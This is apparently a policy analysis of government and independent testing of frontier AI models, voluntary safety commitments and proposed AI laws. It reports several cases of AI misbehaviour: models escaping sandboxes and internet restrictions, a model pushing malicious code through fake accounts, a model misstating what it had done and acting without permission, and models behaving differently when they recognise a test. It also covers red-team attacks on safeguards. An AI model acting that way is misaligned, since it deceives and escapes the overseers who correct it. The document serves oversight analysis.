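Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found a range of weaknesses, some before launch and some after. Because of one weakness, the company redesigned the filter system instead of patching only that flaw.

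NIST confirmed at the time that the improvements resulted from the testing. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and neither mentioned a finding that changed a launch date. Any company would also want to fix these flaws, since customers would stop using a product that let strangers into their accounts. The two companies' reports are therefore good evidence that government testers find problems companies miss, but much weaker evidence of what a company does when a fix is expensive.

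CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the product after launch. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can be more valuable than a single test before release.

### Developers who stay out

A voluntary scheme can't ensure that every relevant developer takes part. CAISI's five known agreements leave out Meta, Amazon and every foreign company. The five do cover the developers of the strongest American models, which makes the gaps less serious, but other developers catch up. Models with public weights have done so on cyber tasks within months.

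An agreement also reveals little about what a company will do with the results. xAI signed one with CAISI in May 2026. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gave xAI a failing grade. It found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

The government can test models with public weights without the developer's agreement, but it can't recall them. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that such rankings penalise open models. It argued that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that models anyone can examine are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Outside researchers can indeed study a public model far more thoroughly than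 a closed one. But if a model could really help with a biological weapon, finding out after publication is too late. For open models, the developer's consent therefore matters most in the weeks before publication, and the NSA's voluntary programme excludes them altogether.

### Late and missing tests

The 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March, labelled it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it was honouring those promises and that UK AISI had tested the model, but Time magazine reported that UK AISI received it only after the March release.

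A model can do the same harm whether its developer labels it "experimental" or a full release. Google's position is defensible if experimental versions don't count as releases, and companies do learn a lot from early users. But if the developer decides when a model counts as released, it can test the model after the public has it and still say that it tested before release.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without testing by UK AISI, only weeks after the institute reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted that neither side would say whether British testers would get the model later. A later test could still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone used the model.

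According to ITPro, the White House's request that September to put American tests first affected three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Mythos 5.1 case shouldn't be overstated, since American organisations had tested the model and only approved partners could use it. The loss was a second opinion from UK AISI, the institute that publishes the most. UK AISI had no contract to enforce, so it could only ask for access.

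### Models that have no release date

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI models can be dangerous long before release, but pre-deployment evaluation is based on the assumption that the danger begins at release. Many of the known cases involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

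The voluntary arrangements work badly for models that a company keeps to itself. Executive Order 14409 ties the government's access to the date when trusted partners get the model, and these models have no such date. The company's staff may still use them for months to write code and run experiments, with access to systems that no customer could reach.

Testing doesn't have to be tied to a launch, though. Anthropic gave both institutes access at various stages of development, and in November 2026 OpenAI went further with private evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study selected models, including some not yet public, to find out whether they could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring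 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. These are better terms than any government is publicly known to have for internal models. OpenAI made the offer under pressure, in the same week that California sued it over incidents that the state's attorney general numbered at 80.

### Depth of access, and models that recognise a test

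A willing company can give testers very deep access. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without certain restrictions, internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, and documents on weaknesses it knew about. Its staff were in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

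Outside attackers don't have this help, so they may struggle to find the weaknesses that testers find with it. OpenAI made this point about some of UK AISI's findings. It is still the right way to test, because a defence that survives a well-informed attack will probably survive one made with less information. But no known agreement entitles a government to this much access, and a company that gave it for one model could give testers only ordinary customer access to the next.

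Even testers with complete access may be misled if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos in simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could a greater ability to recognise tests. For example, if Mythos 5.1 recognised 62.5% of the runs as tests and never misbehaved in those, but still misbehaved in 80% of the 37.5% it took to be real, its overall rate would also be 30%.

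Anthropic itself cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict real behaviour. It and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Believing that a situation is simulated doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated, and that belief may have made it more reckless.

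The problem is less severe for tests of skill. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't fake one, so a model that takes over a simulated network has the skill. Testers can also look for hidden abilities by retraining a model or reading its reasoning, which is another reason depth matters. No form of access can currently guarantee how a model will behave when nobody is watching, and a law requiring tests would have the same limitation.

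### Who sees the findings

Government testers can publish their findings under voluntary agreements. In December 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarised what the American and British institutes had found in each area they tested, with a longer technical report. Since June 2026, orders from the White House, not the companies, have barred CAISI from publishing such assessments.

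There are reasonable grounds for keeping test results confidential, since companies may be franker with testers who won't embarrass them and a detailed report can help attackers. But if nothing is published, then even if every flaw gets fixed, customers can't compare developers, other scientists can't find mistakes in the tests, and Congress can't tell whether spending $10 million a year achieves anything. A short notice that a test took place, how long it lasted and whether the developer has dealt with the findings would give attackers almost no help.

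### When the result is bad

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company was to define for itself which risks were intolerable. A company can therefore keep the promise by raising its threshold.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's argument that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, and this case supports that argument.

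It supports him only up to a point. OpenAI's own tests, not a government's, revealed the problem, and a model that misleads its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The market gives a developer much less reason to hold back a model with the abilities CAISI looks for, because a model that faithfully helps its user break into a power company has no defect from that user's point of view.

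There is less evidence about the effects of government findings. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, UK AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model launched cyberattacks on its own significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). There is no public sign that OpenAI restricted the model as a result. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after an early version had broken through UK AISI's hardest simulated network in testing. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that the company told the press the public version had tighter safeguards and that broader access required extra security vetting. The test may have led to these safeguards, as testing should, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had planned them anyway.

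No government test is publicly known to have stopped or delayed an American release, apart from the June 2026 restrictions, which officials imposed or requested outside the testing agreements.

### Changes of government and of strategy

Voluntary testing has been more durable than one might have expected. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* points out that CAISI began under President Biden and grew stronger under President Trump, and recommends that the government build on it. Testing continued after the executive order behind it was repealed, and through two changes of name. Apparently, an arrangement that both sides find useful can survive a hostile change of government if the new officials can describe it as their own.

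The terms of voluntary testing can change quickly. The White House dropped its request about UK AISI within three weeks, according to a Telegraph account cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days before the Telegraph account appeared, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Ten days before that statement, the president had been telling companies to police themselves.

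Companies change their commitments too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, since a company that stops alone loses customers without making the others safer. But a pledge with that condition gives no protection during a race between companies, which is when people would need it.

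### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

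The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

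These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard model weights, so the true rate of compliance could be higher than 53%. Other features of the scoring push the figure up. Companies that make no audio or images could get all four points for watermarking without doing anything, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for a good step even where the company was also doing the opposite. We also can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed anything, because it doesn't include companies that never signed. The firmest finding is that the White House set up no way to check whether anyone kept the promises.

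The Seoul commitments had a deadline, which makes them easier to judge. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set danger thresholds and explain what the company will do about them, before the next summit in February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the promise (announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). The test was strict, since a company that missed one component failed. Around the same time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 published policies, including a draft from xAI, and several signatories with none. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI also missed its own 10 May deadline for finishing the draft.

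*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored what 12 published frameworks commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could score much higher just by adopting one another's commitments.

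The wording of the companies' frameworks is more telling than the comparison with aviation, which Stelling and colleagues accept is harsh on a young industry. A company may do more than its framework promises, but most wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and left unclear who has the final say. Several measured risk against what competitors had already released, so one company's lower standard could justify another's. It is hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken such a promise.

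The Future of Life Institute's grades are the most recent, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Axios points out that the institute has long called for drastic action on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might well have given higher grades. Some of the factual findings are easier to check than the grades. For example, the index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and the institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

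### Why a developer says yes, and when it would say no

A simple calculation explains much of this record. Let V be what a test is worth to the developer, in flaws found and in reassurance for customers. Let p be the amount by which refusing raises the chance of government restrictions, R the cost of those restrictions, and D the cost of delaying the release. The developer gains from taking part if

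V + pR > D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is worth $20 million to a developer. Refusing it would raise the chance of restrictions by 10 percentage points. Those restrictions would cost the developer $300 million, so taking the test also avoids an expected loss of $30 million. The test delays the release by 20 days at $2 million a day, which costs $40 million. The developer takes part because the total benefit of $50 million exceeds the cost of the delay.

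Then a rival releases a comparable model and customers start to leave, so each day of delay costs the developer $4 million. The delay now costs $80 million in total, while the benefit is still $50 million, so the developer declines. To change its mind, the government would have to double the threat, so that refusing made restrictions more than 20 percentage points more likely, or cut the delay to less than 12.5 days.

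| Situation (invented figures, $ million) | V | pR | D | Takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival, 20-day test | 20 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Rival has released, 20-day test | 20 | 30 | 80 | No |
| Rival has released, 10-day test that finds less | 15 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| No close rival, but cooperating gives little protection | 20 | 9 | 40 | No |
| Rival has released, but the test runs during other preparations | 20 | 30 | 5 | Yes |

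The third row is probably the most realistic. A developer rarely has to choose between a full test and none, because it can give testers fewer days. Competition should therefore lead to short tests more often than open refusals. This is consistent with what is known, which is that the leading companies take part, officials describe the relationships warmly, and nobody discloses how long the testers get.

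The fourth row shows how the government can weaken its own threat, which depends on how much difference refusing makes. If developers concluded from the controls on Anthropic in June 2026 that cooperation protects nobody, p would fall from 10 points to, say, 3, and the same test would no longer be worth the delay.

The calculation leaves out some motives. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, when there was little threat of restrictions, so they either valued the tests highly or cared about the risks for their own sake. The calculation also deliberately excludes harm to outsiders, except where it would cost the developer money. This omission is more serious, because a developer can make the right decision for its shareholders and still release a model that it should have tested for another month.

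If every developer waited equally long, none would lose customers to the others and D would stay low, but each developer gains by going first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried voluntary safety schemes for long enough to have results. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association made the codes a condition of membership, but in the early years no outsider checked compliance and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

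In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, adjusted for the size and type of plant. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies with poor records can join to improve their reputation and change very little.

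Companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways the figures don't measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and found a worse result for the programme. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members.

American nuclear operators had a better experience. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. Good grades also lower a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited INPO with improving how companies ran their reactors.

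Another serious accident at any nuclear plant could have closed them all, so each company had reason to care about the worst-run plant. INPO also had the backing of a public regulator. For years INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about bad management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after operators were caught sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

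Early Responsible Care offered a good name (V) with almost no threat behind it, and companies lost little by joining and doing nothing. INPO's members faced a large R and a believable p. AI testing lies between the two. The controls of June 2026 made the threat believable, and after the Hugging Face intrusion all the large developers faced demands for regulation, so each developer, like the nuclear operators, partly depends on the others' conduct. But American power companies in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies. They could show a neighbour their mistakes without losing a customer, and no rival could take their market while a reactor was shut down for repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such protection from competition. INPO's secrecy is a fair argument for confidential AI tests, but its grades at least reached every other company in the industry, and a regulator published its own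 findings.

### The White House Accord

The newest voluntary scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

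Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems nobody meant them to enter.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
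3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Some of this improves on the testing agreements. The controls apply during training, so they cover models that are never scheduled for release, and the board committee can receive bad news without relying on executives who want to launch. OpenAI has already cited the Accord as a reason for its agreements with the four private evaluators.

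However, none of the Accord's four layers involves the US institute or the NSA, so a company could satisfy all of them without letting the government test its models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own examiner. INPO applied one set of standards to everyone, but under the Accord two clean reports may not be comparable.

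The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards, which could close that gap. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead Trump's AI task force, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of requests for antitrust exemptions. The companies also accepted that it may make sense over time to turn the measures into law, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

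The Accord had no public timetable for two months. On 3 December the task force met the signatories and the White House announced dates, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

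Deadlines make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, as happened with xAI's framework in 2025. It will be easy to see in January whether each signatory has hired an auditor. The minimum standards will be harder to judge, because the companies write them and the announced milestones don't include publishing the standards or the auditors' findings.

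## What would binding rules add?

A company that ignores the Accord pays no fine. A law could turn similar promises into duties to test models, give outside testers access, report results and accidents, accept an audit, and hold back a model that fails. California and the European Union already impose some of these duties, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. None of the four routinely makes developers submit unreleased models to a government tester. A US Senate bill would, but Congress has not passed it.

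### Thresholds, dates and penalties

Illinois's frontier AI law (SB 315) closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), borrows much of the same language. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

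| Law or bill | Main threshold | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 computing operations in training | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
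| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; most duties need $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Not law | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees when it was introduced on 23 July 2026, and there is no public sign of a vote since. Like any pending bill, it lapses if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

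### Testing, and letting others test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulated attack, and to reduce any serious risks they find. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details and covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it must normally bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show that it complies with the Act.

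Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself when a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or when the office is investigating a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. No state law gives American officials a comparable power. But the EU law doesn't require the AI Office to test any model before launch.

The state laws leave the choice of tests to the company. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it checks its models for catastrophic risks and then follow it, so the law requires little testing of a developer whose framework includes little.

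US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and make it compulsory for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As introduced, the bill would allow developers to release a model only if they take part in the programme, whether or not the model passes the tests.

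The two bills discussed earlier, H.R. 9363 and S. 3952, would give CAISI a legal basis without obliging anyone to use it. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have established CAISI in law and had it certify private auditors. Its federal testing programme was also voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, would give oversight to a new under secretary of commerce and assigns CAISI no role by name.

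### Reporting results and incidents

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which the voluntary agreements aren't known to require.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate clause covers some cases where a model deceives its developer.

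The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury requirement and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets the reporting rule as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. Under that interpretation, OpenAI might have had to report its escaped agents by 30 June 2026, three days after the alert about their message board and 16 days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A report would have given federal officials a reason to ask why the test was still running, though it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in.

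### Accepting an audit

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed from the RAISE Act during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. California took a smaller step in October 2026 with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reported. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

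A company can pass an audit of this kind with a bad plan. For example, if its framework commits it to testing for cyber risks only after release, it can wait until then to test and still comply.

The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Besides the yearly compliance audit, they would need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It would also cover models the company uses only internally.

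Under the bill's generous definition of "adequate", a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model might bring $100 billion in benefits and have a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected loss would be $10 billion, so it would pass, even though few people would accept a nuclear reactor with a 1% chance of disaster.

### Holding back a release

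Under Article 93, the European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Companies that sign the Code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. New York's original bill would have banned releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law doesn't contain that ban.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release by emergency order if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has these steps:

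1. The secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show adequate evidence.
3. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on new findings.
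4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but except on constitutional grounds it can't challenge the provisional one before then.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems aimed at episodes like the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. It might not have stopped them, since Commerce could have argued it was acting on other grounds, such as the risk of foreign military use. A mistaken provisional order could also keep a model off the market for 45 days, longer than the 18 days those controls lasted.

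Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants broader powers. In June, Amodei called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail compulsory tests, as Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reported. The outline of 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends this to models that nobody outside the company uses. It has five parts:

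- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally;
- compulsory tests by government agencies or testers they license, with power to block training and internal use as well as release;
- outside evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

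Amodei presents these as principles rather than a bill, and does not support a general pause. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has proposed a ban on superintelligent systems, thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### A failed test, one week before launch

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to launch a model next Monday. Today its outside testers find that the model can take over a well-defended company network and that a simple trick gets past its safeguards. The table assumes the state laws are fully in force and treats each federal proposal as if it were law.

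| Rules | Did the test have to happen? | Who must learn the result? | Can officials stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's US testing agreements | No | Nobody else, as far as is known | Not under the agreements |
| State laws | Only if the company's framework promised it | The public, in a summary on launch day | No, but breaking the framework risks a fine |
| EU AI Act with its Code | Yes, in some form | The AI Office | Yes, within the EU |
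| FRONTIER Act | Only if the framework or the verifier called for it | The public at launch; the commerce secretary within 72 hours if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, by emergency order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, in the Energy Department's programme | The Energy Department | If the company hasn't taken part |
| Amodei's outline | Yes, by an agency or a licensed tester | The government or independent evaluators | Yes, after a set procedure |

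The FRONTIER Act could work fast enough. If the verifier reached its conclusion today, the secretary would have the case by Thursday and could serve an order before Monday. But the verifier would first have to decide that the model could plausibly contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in on a simulated network isn't enough to establish that.

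Under the state laws, the company could probably launch on schedule and publish a redacted summary. The fines are small for a company of this size. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, half of what one day's delay cost in the earlier invented example. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, enough to change the decision.

Under any of these rules, the developer would probably strengthen the safeguard and launch a little late. The law matters most when the fix is slow and a competitor has just released a better model.

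### Would compulsory tests slow everything down?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the idea a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks from August 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks predicted that models would wait in line for testing, approvals would take years, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and China would win.

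Models may have to queue if the testing agency is small. Suppose a test takes 20 working days, developers submit 20 models a year at random times, and the agency has two teams. The teams could test 25 models a year, but the average model would still wait about 18 working days for its test to begin. A third team would cut the wait to about two days. Congress could also let companies launch after a set deadline, but an understaffed agency would then let models through untested.

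A law's effect on the race with China depends on whether it delays only releases or development too. If a company keeps training its next model during a 30-day test, each release arrives a month later, but the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. A month is about an eighth of the gap that CAISI measured between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier. Amodei's waiting period would set American companies back more, because it is meant to slow development itself.

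Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A law would keep a cautious company from falling behind its American rivals. Amodei relies on tighter chip export limits to address Chinese rivals, and Congress was negotiating those limits in December as part of a defence bill.

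### Rules that age

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring testing, because an agency can change the tests each year.

Computing thresholds are harder to defend. If developers need half as much computing each year to reach a given ability, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 by one that takes about 1.25 × 10^25. The newer model would fall below the state laws' thresholds but stay above the EU Act's. The Commission can lower or raise the EU threshold, and can also designate models below it for coverage. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so it could stop covering dangerous models as training them takes less computing.

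### Regulatory capture

Sacks also calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his objection that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports his point about fixed costs. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion.

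The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address much of the concern that binding rules would burden small companies. A start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years wouldn't need an audit. But the bill counts a model's original training as well as later adjustments, so a small company that adapts a very large public model might count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents. Congress could fix this by defining the term more clearly. Exempting all small developers would be risky, because safety advocates also worry about downloadable models with few guardrails.

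Critics also ask who the auditors would be. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that they would come from a safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Even if the commentary is wrong about motives, the field is small and conflicts of interest are likely. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, and congressional auditors would report on the market every year. But strict independence rules could leave too few qualified verifiers.

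The large companies don't necessarily want regulation only to protect themselves. They also have a clear interest in weaker rules. In June, OpenAI asked Congress to adopt the main state requirements nationally and then prevent states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would block state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

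### Less candour, and too few testers

CAISI can't fine a developer that shares an embarrassing result today. If a law required testing, the developer's lawyers would read every report before it was shared. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already has one framework written to comply with SB 53 and a separate policy that it uses itself. He supports compulsory assessments but doubts that anyone knows how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game.

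Aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI law could likewise protect companies that disclose a problem early, while punishing those that hide one. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but doesn't offer leniency to companies that disclose problems early.

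Weak government capacity is the most serious practical objection to binding rules. A centre with a regular budget of $10 million can't examine every frontier model thoroughly, and making testing mandatory wouldn't give it more testers. Private verifiers would reduce its work, but the government would still have to license them and understand their reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law in January 2027, companies could have until mid-2028 to do so. New York is building its own expertise with a testing centre at Binghamton University, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

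### Foreign models, and what still depends on goodwill

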